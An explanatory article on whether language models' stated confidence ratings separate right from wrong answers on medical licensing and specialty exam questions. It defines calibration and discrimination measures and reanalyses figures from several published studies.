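# Whether language models' stated confidence tracks correctness on professional licensing exam questions

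## Stated confidence and how it is compared with correctness

Users can ask a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, how sure it is of an answer. The model's stated confidence is its reply, usually a number or a grade, such as 90 out of 100 or 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. If this tended to be high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong, users could accept the confident answers and look up the others.

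Researchers have tested whether language models' stated confidence tracks correctness, mostly on questions from medical licensing and specialist certification exams. They usually find that it differs little between right and wrong answers. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models and found that each model's average confidence differed by less than six percentage points between right and wrong answers.

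Six points could be a lot or very little, depending on how the researchers asked the model for its confidence, how widely its ratings vary, and what else they measured. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another with the same answers.

### The exams

A licensing exam is one that a state requires before someone may practise a profession. In the United States, each state medical board grants its own licences, and all of them accept the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). According to the USMLE, it consists of three exams, called Steps, that candidates take at different points in their training.

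Board certification concerns a specialty such as neurology or surgery. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) sets the standards for 24 specialty boards, and its *Discover Your Future as a Board Certified Physician* presents certification as a credential beyond the licence, one that employers and patients often look for. Price explains in *Clarifying the Difference Between Medical Licensure and Board Certification* that a licence shows only that a doctor has met the minimum requirements for "undifferentiated" practice. Doctors take the specialty exam after most or all of residency, their supervised training, and according to ABMS they have three to seven years to take it, depending on the board.

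Poland has the same two stages. Medical graduates sit the Medical Final Examination (LEK), which has 200 questions with five options each, set by the state's Centre for Medical Examinations (CEM). They must pass it to get a licence, according to the Medical University of Lublin's *LEK* page. Doctors who want to be recognised as specialists must later pass the State Specialization Examination (PES), according to Adam Mickiewicz University's *State Specialization Exam (PES) 2018-2022*. Its written part has 120 questions, also with five options, and candidates who score 75% are exempt from the oral part, as *Can ChatGPT pass the polish national medical specialization examination* describes for orthopaedics.

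Some countries also hold residency entrance exams, which rank graduates competing for training places. These exams are not sharply distinct from licensing exams. Filipek, Pisklak and colleagues found in *Can they blame it on the final?* that a Polish graduate's result on the final exam is a significant factor in the choice of specialty.

Researchers test language models on professional licensing exams largely because the exams are convenient. Each question has one official answer, human pass marks exist for comparison, and there are many questions available. Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024) collected more than 24,000 from Polish licensing and specialty exams alone. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* (Siam, Varela and colleagues, 2025) treats the USMLE as a standard benchmark.

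*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, reports that models routinely exceed human performance on licensing exams, but that how this carries over to clinical practice is not well characterised. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, five models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 79% and 93% on two sittings of the anaesthesiology exam. At those scores, roughly 7% to 21% of answers are wrong, and someone reading a single answer can't tell from the score whether it is one of them. A confidence rating is supposed to help the reader judge how likely that answer is to be correct.

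### Asking for the number

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for a number along with the answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models this way on 2,522 questions modelled on the USMLE. The fixed reply template had one sentence for the letter of the answer and one for a confidence rating from 0 (not confident) to 100 (absolutely confident). The models used only a handful of the 101 possible values, because their ratings were above 80 and in multiples of five. Some researchers use a scale from 0 to 10 instead, which probably loses little detail given how few values the models used.

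Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked for the model's confidence after it had answered. The model first explained and gave its answer to a question from MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical exam questions. Their program then sent the question and answer back and requested a score from 0, "definitely uncertain", to 100, "definitely certain". This second request refers to "the proposed answer" without identifying it as the model's own. It also has the model rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where a higher number means more certainty. A model that took "uncertainty" literally would have reversed the scale, but Boie and colleagues report a fairly close match between scores and accuracy, which suggests that this seldom happened.

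Other studies use a short scale with a verbal label for each grade. *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023) used a prompt with five grades, from 1 (no confidence) through 4 ("likely") to 5 ("without doubt"). *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same wording with eight models. In both studies the model writes its letter first, then an explanation, then the grade, so it has already argued for its answer when it rates its confidence. Because the grades have no agreed percentage values, researchers can check whether right answers receive higher grades than wrong ones, but not whether answers graded 4 are right as often as they should be.

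A model can also divide its confidence among all the options. Omar and colleagues had each model give a percentage for each of four options, with a total of 100. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used general-knowledge and admission-test questions and asked for a probability between 0 and 1 for each option. When the probabilities did not add up to 1, they divided each by the total, so that 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 became roughly 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 and 0. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model could not choose one option while giving another a higher probability. When the shares for four options must total 100%, the highest cannot be below 25%, whereas a single confidence rating can be as low as zero.

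Confidence figures collected in different formats are not directly comparable. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 63% when Omar and colleagues had it divide 100 points among the answer options, but was typically 90 or more when Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a single number. The two studies also used different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference, but the lower figure is not enough to conclude that the model had become less confident.

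The test settings may matter too. Almomani and colleagues opened a new chat for every question so that earlier questions and answers would not influence later ones. In a long shared chat, the model's input includes all its previous ratings. Bentegeac and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0. Boie and colleagues left it at the default of 1, so repeating their test could give somewhat different answers and ratings. In all of these formats, the confidence is text that the model writes. It differs from the token probability, which is the probability that the model assigns internally to each piece of its output.

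### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 75 right, and states 75% confidence in every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 75% of the answers it rated at 75% are right. But the ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check, since the 25 wrong answers have the same rating as the right ones. A user who already knew the model's overall score would learn nothing from them.

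A hypothetical model B also gets 75 of the 100 questions right. It states 99% confidence after every right answer and 95% after every wrong one. These numbers are very poor estimates of probability, because the answers marked 95% are never right. But a user who noticed the pattern could find every error by looking for the answers marked 95%.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other, as A has only calibration and B has only discrimination. Which matters more depends on the use. Someone who wants to know how far to trust an answer marked 90% needs calibration, while someone with time to recheck ten answers out of a hundred needs discrimination. Discrimination is arguably harder to do without.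 If a model's ratings separate right from wrong but run too high, an analyst can use graded answers to convert them into accurate percentages (B's 95 becomes 0), but cannot identify A's errors by converting its ratings.

The medical literature does not always use the two words this way. Almomani and colleagues use "calibration" for a rank correlation between confidence and correctness. This correlation measures discrimination, because subtracting 20 points from every rating would leave it unchanged.

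### The measures

Let c be the stated confidence on a question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let n be the number of questions. The mean of y is the accuracy.

The simplest measure of discrimination is the confidence gap:

gap = (mean of c over the right answers) − (mean of c over the wrong answers)

The gap between mean confidence on correct and incorrect answers has a weakness, since it depends on how widely the model spreads its ratings. Model B has a gap of only four points, even though it rates every correct answer above every incorrect one. Several medical studies instead report a point-biserial correlation, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of all the ratings and multiplied by √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)). Dividing by the standard deviation removes the dependence on spread.

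AUROC uses only the order of the ratings. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a curve that plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. There is an easier way to think of it. Pair every right answer with every wrong answer, and count the pairs in which the right one has the higher confidence:

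AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

A value of 0.5 means the ratings carry no information about which answers are right, and 1 means every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one. Model A scores 0.5 because all its pairs are ties, and model B scores 1.

Overconfidence concerns calibration and is a plain difference of averages. Michael and colleagues take this definition from psychology:

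overconfidence = (mean of c) − (accuracy)

Model A comes out at zero and model B at 23 points. Because it compares only averages, overconfidence can be zero for a model that rates itself far too high on half the questions and far too low on the other half. The expected calibration error (ECE) closes this loophole. The analyst sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages those distances with the size of the bins as weights:

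ECE = Σ (size of bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The choice of bins affects the result. Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. Bentegeac and colleagues adapt the bin widths to the data, because otherwise nearly all the answers would fall into the top one or two bins.

Boie and colleagues found average ECEs across 20 medical specialties of 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. A low ECE does not show that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right on 90% of the questions and stated 95% confidence on every one would have an ECE of 0.05, lower than any of the four, but an AUROC of 0.5. ECE also does not measure how often a model is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues take an ECE of 0.10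 to mean that at least one decision in ten is "confidently wrong". A model that always states 60% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.10 without being highly confident in any answer. A model that always states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same ECE because it is underconfident.

The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, and lower is better:

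Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c − y)²

The Brier penalty is 1 for a wrong answer given with a confidence of 1, 0.64 for a wrong answer at 0.8, and 0.01 for a right answer at 0.9. Stating the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so ratings with a higher score do worse than a constant. Model A, which states such a constant, scores 0.188. Model B scores 0.226, which is worse, although its ratings would let a user find every error. The Brier score alone can therefore mislead someone who mainly wants to catch mistakes.

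When the bins are simply the distinct ratings that the model used, the score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each rating and the accuracy at that rating. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each rating and the overall accuracy. It is higher when the ratings better separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

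### A worked example from a Polish specialty exam

Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026) printed every answer and confidence rating from their test in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, so all of these measures can be calculated by hand. In August 2025 they typed the 120 questions from that spring's gastroenterology PES into ChatGPT, in Polish. GPT-4o ran in its standard mode and GPT-5 ran with "Thinking" switched on. For each question, each model chose a letter and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. GPT-5 got 104 questions right and GPT-4o got 102, both far above the 60% pass mark.

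A tally of the printed list gives these counts:

| Rating | GPT-5 right | GPT-5 wrong | Share right | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 5 | 92% | 52 | 7 | 88% |
| 9 | 39 | 5 | 89% | 45 | 8 | 85% |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 55% | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | – |

Neither model gave a confidence rating below 7. Within the narrow range they used, both models had a smaller share of correct answers at lower ratings.

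GPT-5's right answers have a mean confidence rating of 9.48 and its wrong answers a mean of 8.88, a gap of 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. The AUROC compares each of the 104 right answers with each of the 16 wrong ones, which gives 1,664 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 878 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher rating in 270, and the two tie in 516. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (878 + 258) / 1,664, or 0.68. There are many ties because the model almost always gives a rating of 9 or 10.

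Computing overconfidence, ECE and the Brier score also requires converting each rating to a probability. The obvious conversion takes 10 as 100%, 9 as 90% and so on. GPT-5's mean confidence is then 94% and its accuracy is 86.7%, so it is overconfident by 7.3 points. Its ECE, with one bin for each rating, is the same (0.073) because its accuracy is below its stated confidence at all four ratings. Its Brier score is 0.112, slightly better than the 0.116 it would get by stating 86.7% every time.

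| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Mean confidence | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Overconfidence | 7.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Confidence gap (0–10 scale) | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| ECE | 0.073 | 0.093 |
| Brier score | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Brier score of a constant | 0.116 | 0.128 |

GPT-4o does worse on every line. Its Brier score is higher, and therefore worse, than the score from ignoring its ratings and assuming that every answer has an 85% chance of being correct.

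A rating of 10 may not mean complete certainty. Jaworski and colleagues defined the top of the scale as maximum confidence but did not tell the models what percentage each step stood for. If a 10 means 95%, GPT-5's overconfidence drops from 7.3 points to 4.7. The gap on the original scale and the AUROC do not depend on converting ratings to percentages, which is a good reason to prefer them for short scales.

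Ratings with an AUROC of 0.68 can help a user find some errors but leave many others undetected. If a gastroenterologist rechecked every GPT-5 answer rated 8 or lower, they would review 13 answers, including 6 of the model's 16 errors. A random selection of 13 answers would include fewer than two errors on average. The other 10 errors were rated 9 or 10. Rechecking the answers rated 9 as well would bring the total to 57, nearly half the exam, and would still miss the five errors rated 10. For GPT-4o, the same cut-off of 8 selects 8 answers and catches 3 of its 18 errors.

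Jaworski and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation of 0.28 between confidence and correctness for GPT-5, and a non-significant correlation of 0.14 for GPT-4o. They conclude that GPT-5 has better calibration and "improved metacognitive reliability". The claim about calibration is doubtful, because splitting the Brier scores into their terms gives a miscalibration of 0.010 for both models. The models differ in resolution, which is 0.013 for GPT-5 and 0.004 for GPT-4o. On this exam, GPT-5's stated confidence therefore separated correct from incorrect answers somewhat better than GPT-4o's, but it matched the actual rate of correct answers about equally well.

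It is also uncertain whether GPT-5 is better at this than GPT-4o. Jaworski and colleagues tested each correlation against zero but not against the other, and the intervals around the two (0.12 to 0.42, and −0.05 to 0.31) overlap considerably. The AUROCs are also uncertain. By DeLong's standard method, the 95% interval is about 0.53 to 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.45 to 0.73 for GPT-4o. These intervals are wide because the models made few errors. GPT-5 made only 16, so its AUROC depends heavily on how it rated them. If it had rated just three of those answers 10 instead of 8, its AUROC would have been 0.55.

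Two of the 16 answers marked wrong are not clearly errors. CEM annulled both questions after the exam because of concerns about their clarity, which left no correct letter in the key, so any answer counted as wrong. GPT-5 rated one of these answers 10 and the other 8. Excluding the two questions changes its results only slightly, raising its accuracy to 88.1% and its AUROC to 0.69. However, the models gave the same wrong letter on 12 questions, including the two annulled ones, and Jaworski and colleagues allow that ambiguous wording may have contributed to such errors. When a question is flawed, a high rating on a "wrong" answer is little evidence that the model was overconfident.

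The design has other limitations. Each model answered all 120 questions in a single chat, so its ratings are not independent, and early 9s and 10s may have led to more high ratings later. Each model answered each question only once, so the results don't show how much the ratings vary by chance. The questions were in Polish, and the models' ratings might differ in English. GPT-5 had its thinking feature on while GPT-4o ran in standard mode, so any advantage for GPT-5 could come from the extra reasoning as much as from the newer model.

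## Studies that put many models through the same licensing questions

The Polish gastroenterology test involved two models and one exam, so its weak ratings could be specific to those models or that exam. Omar and colleagues gave the same questions to twelve models. The journal's page lists 47 journal articles that cite their paper. They submitted it in September 2024, so the strongest models they could include were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

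### Twelve models on five specialist exams

The questions came from a public collection, *NEJM Medical Board Residency Exams Question Answering Benchmark* (Katz and Cohen, 2023), which contains five official board exams, one each in internal medicine, general surgery, pediatrics, psychiatry, and obstetrics and gynecology. The pass mark was 65%. Israeli residents took these exams in 2022 to qualify as specialists, although Omar and colleagues describe them as licensing exams from 2023.

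The five exams supplied 655 questions. Omar and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, changing the style but keeping every clinical detail, which brought the total to 1,965. Two board-certified physicians compared a random fifth of the questions with the originals and found no change in clinical meaning. Each model ran at its default settings and received the same prompt, which required it to answer the question and divide 100 percentage points among the four options.

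That format does not suit questions with more than one correct answer. Katz and Cohen note that there are some of these, and the key to their sample question, on where the body secretes the hormone ghrelin, lists both B and C. A model that identified both answers would have to split its points between them, stating about 50% for each even though each is correct. Omar and colleagues do not explain in the article how they scored these questions. If there were many, they would have lowered the confidence on right answers and made the gap look smaller than it was.

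The twelve models' stated confidence averaged 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The table shows the results for eight of the models. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points and was calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | When right | When wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 67.4 | 3.2 |
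| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 53.6 | 5.9 |
| Gemini | 59.1 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 82.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 76.4 | −1.9 |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 averaged above the 65% pass mark. GPT-4 was barely above it and would have failed the obstetrics and gynecology exam with its score of 54%.

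Seven of the twelve models were overconfident, by 18 to 34 points. Four were underconfident: GPT-4o's mean confidence was 11 points below its accuracy, and Llama-3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus were underconfident by three to six points. Qwen2-72B's mean confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but it was only two points higher when the model was right than when it was wrong.

Omar and colleagues also compared the models with each other and found a correlation of −0.40 between a model's accuracy and its mean confidence on right answers, so the weaker models tended to state higher confidence. A user who picked the model with the highest stated confidence would have picked Gemini, which came seventh in accuracy. The correlation does not show whether any one model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

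The evidence for this correlation is also weaker than its P value of 0.001 suggests. With twelve models, a correlation of −0.40 has a P value of about 0.2. A value near 0.001 requires about 60 data points, and the methods section suggests that Omar and colleagues used 60, one for each of the twelve models in each of five specialties. But a model's five results are not independent, since a model that states high confidence in surgery probably does so in pediatrics too.

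It is more useful to compare accuracy with the confidence gap. Across the twelve models in the published table, the two have a correlation of 0.68 (P about 0.02), so the more accurate models also tended to have larger gaps. Two pairs of models suggest that larger models do somewhat better too, although this is not much evidence. Omar and colleagues conclude that a model's size has no consistent relation to its gap, citing Qwen2-72B and the much smaller Qwen2-7B, which both had gaps of about two points. However, these gaps have opposite signs, because the larger model was more confident when it was right and the smaller one was more confident when it was wrong. The same is true of the two Llama-3 models, with gaps of 5.9 points for the larger and −0.6 for the smaller.

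### Discrepancies in the published figures

Several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives a range of gaps from 0.6 to 5.4 points, with GPT-4o's the largest. In the paper's table, however, Llama-3-70B has a larger gap of 5.9 points, and the smallest is −0.4, for Llama OpenBio, a medical version of Llama. One sentence in the results attributes the 5.4-point gap to GPT-4, whose gap was 1.2, presumably a mistake for GPT-4o.

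The range in the abstract also doesn't show whether each model was more confident when it was right or when it was wrong. Four of the twelve models (Qwen2-7B, GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Llama OpenBio) were more confident when they were wrong. Omar and colleagues call Qwen2-7B unique in this respect, but it was unique only in being the one model of the four for which they found a statistically significant difference. For these four models, a user who trusted the more confident answers would have done slightly worse than one who ignored the ratings.

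The published overall averages also don't match the table. A plain average of the table gives 74.4% for right answers and 72.8% for wrong ones, each nearly two points below the published figure. The gap barely changes, at 1.6 points instead of 1.7.

The P values are harder to explain. GPT-4o gave about 1,450 right answers and 515 wrong ones. With the published standard deviations, a t test on the individual answers would give a P value below one in a billion for its confidence gap, but Omar and colleagues report 0.006 in the table and 0.003 in the abstract. For Claude 3 Opus they report 0.61, while the same calculation gives about 0.02. For GPT-4 they report 0.07, which is lower than the calculated 0.28.

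They may have tested the averages for each specialty instead. They report GPT-4o's gap as 5.4 points with a standard deviation of 2.3, and a paired t test on those values across five specialties gives a P value of exactly 0.006. If so, each test used only five pairs of numbers, and the P value of 0.61 for Claude 3 Opus would be weak evidence that its gap was really zero.

A test on all 1,965 answers would have the opposite fault, because it would count three versions of one question as three separate questions. A model that answers the original correctly will usually answer the rewritten versions correctly too. If the 1,965 answers were fully independent, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's gap would run from 3.9 to 6.9 points. If each model always gave the same answer and rating to all three versions, there would in effect be only 655 questions, and the interval would widen to between 2.8 and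 8.0 points. The right interval is between these two.

These errors do not change the main finding, because every gap in the table is below six points. But they make the ranking of the models by gap unreliable, in particular the claim that GPT-4o came first.

### How large a gap to expect

Omar and colleagues conclude that a gap of five points gives clinicians no meaningful threshold for deciding which answers are safe. But even a perfectly calibrated model can have a small gap, because the expected size depends on the model's accuracy and how much its ratings vary.

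Let c again be the stated confidence on a question and p the accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In a perfectly calibrated model, a share c of the answers with confidence c are right. The mean of c is therefore p. To get the mean confidence over right answers, weight each rating by the chance that the answer is right, which is c itself:

mean over right answers = (mean of c²) / p

For the wrong answers, the weight is 1 − c:

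mean over wrong answers = (p − mean of c²) / (1 − p)

The variance of the ratings, Var(c), is the mean of c² minus p². Subtracting the second line from the first and simplifying gives

expected gap = Var(c) / (p × (1 − p))

A calibrated model that states 90% confidence in 100 answers and 60% in another 100 would get 90 of the first group right and 60 of the second, for an accuracy of 75%. Its mean confidence would be 78% on the 150 right answers and 66% on the 50 wrong ones, a gap of 12 points. The formula gives the same result, since the variance of the stated confidence (0.15², or 0.0225) divided by 0.75 × 0.25 is 0.12. The model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who saw only the two averages might think it poor.

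Statisticians who predict disease call the confidence gap the "discrimination slope." *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* defines it as the mean predicted risk among people with a disease minus the mean among people without it. In the confidence gap, stated confidence replaces predicted risk, and right and wrong answers replace people with and without the disease.

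The formula divides one term of the Brier score, the resolution, by another, the variance of correctness, p × (1 − p). *How to measure metacognition*, which covers ways of scoring people's confidence in their own judgments, describes resolution as the variance of the probability ratings. That description is exact when the ratings are calibrated. The expected gap is therefore the share of the variance in correctness that a calibrated model's ratings would account for.

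Omar and colleagues published the standard deviation of each model's ratings for right and wrong answers separately. Combining the two gives an overall spread, and from it an expected gap, for each model:

| Model | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected gap | Actual gap | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8 | 13.0 | 5.4 | 0.42 |
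| Llama-3-70B | 23.3 | 23.4 | 5.9 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 15.0 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| Gemini | 16.5 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.9 | 31.2 | −1.2 | −0.04 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 both show small gaps in confidence between right and wrong answers, but for different reasons. Claude's ratings stayed fairly close to 70%, so even perfect calibration would have produced a gap of only about six points, and the actual gap was half that. GPT-4's ratings varied twice as much, and perfect calibration would have produced a gap of 23 points. The actual gap was 1.2 points because its ratings were almost unrelated to whether its answers were right.

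The last column is the slope of a straight line fitted to correctness against confidence, even for badly calibrated models. The gap equals the covariance of confidence and correctness divided by p × (1 − p), so dividing it by the expected gap leaves the covariance divided by Var(c), which is that slope. When GPT-4o's confidence was ten points higher, its accuracy was about four points higher on average. The increase was about five points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about half a point for GPT-4. Adding a constant to every rating leaves the slope unchanged, so the comparison is fair to a model like Gemini, whose ratings are far too high on average.

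The published averages and standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of AUROC, if the ratings for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. The estimates are about 0.60 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.57 for Llama-3-70B and 0.51 for GPT-4. A perfectly calibrated model with GPT-4o's accuracy and spread of ratings would reach only about 0.73.

On the same assumption, GPT-4o's ratings would be little help to someone checking its answers. It gets about 26 of every 100 answers wrong. Rechecking the 20 answers with the lowest confidence would find about 7 of those errors, while rechecking 20 at random would find about 5. Omar and colleagues are therefore right that the ratings are a poor guide to which answers to trust, although the size of the gap alone did not show it.

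These calculations assume that the standard deviations in the table measure the spread across individual questions. The abstract gives a much smaller standard deviation for GPT-4o's confidence, 8.3 points, but the abstract's figures must measure the spread between groups of questions, probably the specialties. It reports a standard deviation of 9.4 points for GPT-4o's accuracy, which would have to be 44 points across individual questions because each answer is either right or wrong. The table's larger figures are more plausible as the spread between individual questions.

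The spread for some of the weaker models is suspiciously large. If a model always chooses the option to which it gives the most points, its confidence cannot fall below 25%. With an average of 82%, the standard deviation can be at most about 32 points, and GPT-3.5 has 28. Either most of its ratings were near 100 and many of the rest were not far above 25, or it sometimes named one letter and gave most of its points to another. In the second case, part of the spread would come from format errors, and the expected gap for GPT-3.5 would be too high, but its actual gap would still be close to zero.

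### A comparison on gastroenterology questions

In March 2025, another group of researchers published a similar comparison on 300 board-style questions from the American College of Gastroenterology's self-assessment tests. They tested more than 30 models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Some were commercial and some were open models that anyone can download. They also included quantized models, which are compressed by storing each internal number with less precision so that they can run on an ordinary computer.

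Each model answered in ordinary text and was supposed to include a confidence score from 0 to 10. A second language model then searched the answer for sentences about confidence and extracted the score. The researchers compared 155 of these extractions with their own reading and found 153 correct.

A bigger problem was that many models left out the confidence score. GPT-3.5 Turbo omitted it on 284 of the 300 questions. The researchers excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo and three other models that gave no score for more than half of the questions, but many of the remaining models also had missing scores. A model's results describe only the questions for which it gave a score, and these may leave out certain kinds of questions. Two models' AUROCs may therefore be based on different questions, even though both models took the same test.

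GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, had the best results, but their AUROCs were only about 0.6. All the models were overconfident, and their confidence ratings showed no obvious relation to the length of the question.

The best models had Brier scores between 0.15 and 0.2. The researchers compare these with 0.25, which they describe as the score of random predictions. A model would score 0.25 by stating 50% confidence every time, so a model that is usually right can very easily do better. A model with 82% accuracy would score 0.15 by stating 82% confidence for every answer, and one with 72% accuracy would score 0.20 by always stating 72%. Brier scores in this range can therefore come from accuracy alone.

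Both comparisons found that even the best models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. For GPT-4o, the three estimates agree more closely than their roughness would suggest. Its AUROC was about 0.6 on the American gastroenterology questions, about 0.60 as implied by the averages Omar and colleagues published, and 0.59 on the Polish gastroenterology exam. These three tests used different questions, two rating formats and at least two languages.

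The studies disagree about whether models are overconfident. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were underconfident when they had to divide 100 points among four options, and overconfident when they rated themselves from 0 to 10. The format probably explains part of the difference, because a model that habitually gives a few points to every option cannot state 95% for the one it chooses. Whether language models appear overconfident on medical exams therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for their confidence. The finding that models' confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers poorly has been more consistent across formats.

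### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the leading models in these two comparisons. Boie and colleagues tested six models, including several more recent ones, on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, the Indian exam collection, drawing 100 from each of 20 specialties. In the article, they report accuracy and ECE but no measure of discrimination.

Their ECEs are also hard to compare between models, because a confident model's accuracy limits how high its ECE can be. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which the last column of this table gives for each model.

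| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |

Gemini 2.5's confidence ratings were hardly better calibrated than if it had rated every answer 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE was about half what it would have been if it had rated every answer 100%, but rating every answer 89% would have done at least as well.

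Boie and colleagues conclude that calibration improved with size in the GPT-5 family, because GPT-5 had a lower ECE than GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Much of that difference could come from GPT-5's higher accuracy. GPT-5's ECE was 0.026 lower than it would have been if the model had always stated 100% confidence. For GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three, the reduction was 0.062. This weakens the case that GPT-5 assesses itself better than GPT-5-nano, though it doesn't prove the reverse.

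The differences between specialties have the same problem. Averaged over the models, ECE was lowest for dermatology (0.041) and highest for social and preventive medicine (0.141), which were also the specialties with the highest and lowest accuracy, respectively. Boie and colleagues suggest that models may have seen more dermatology in training, or that preventive medicine questions may have less clear-cut answers, but they did not test either explanation. Chance also accounts for a small part of each figure. With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% for every answer would have an average ECE of about 0.02.

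Results for models that reason at length before answering are less encouraging. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compares several ways of estimating such models' confidence on different sets of questions, and finds MedMCQA exceptionally difficult. Nearly all the methods produced flat calibration curves on it, meaning accuracy hardly rose with confidence. This does not necessarily contradict the low ECEs that Boie and colleagues found on MedMCQA, because a model also has a low ECE if its confidence ratings all stay close to its overall accuracy.

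Good discrimination seems possible on medical multiple-choice questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tests six "decision models", which assign a probability to the option they select instead of writing a rating as text. On 1,273 questions, their AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. The two best were JEV 1.13 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. JEV gave a probability of at least 0.90 to 877 of its answers, and only 15 of those were wrong. Solar Decide, another of the six, was wrong on 11% of the answers to which it gave a probability of at least 0.90, so this kind of output does not guarantee reliable confidence. These models are newer than those that Omar and colleagues tested, and they answered different questions, so comparing the two studies cannot separate the effect of the output format from that of better models.

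## Reports on single exams, from neurology to nursing

Most reports on licensing-style questions are smaller than these comparisons. Researchers give the questions from one exam to one or a few chatbots and ask them to rate their confidence in each answer on a short scale. They mark the answers against the official key and test whether the ratings of right and wrong answers differ by more than chance would explain. Some researchers suggest using the ratings as a guide to reliability, while others tell readers to ignore them.

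The usual test is the Mann–Whitney U test. Its U is the same count of pairs that AUROC uses, so dividing a published U by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC, or one minus the AUROC if the researchers counted from the other group. When the ratings take only two values, or when researchers split them at a cut-off, there is a shortcut:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers rated high − share of wrong answers rated high)

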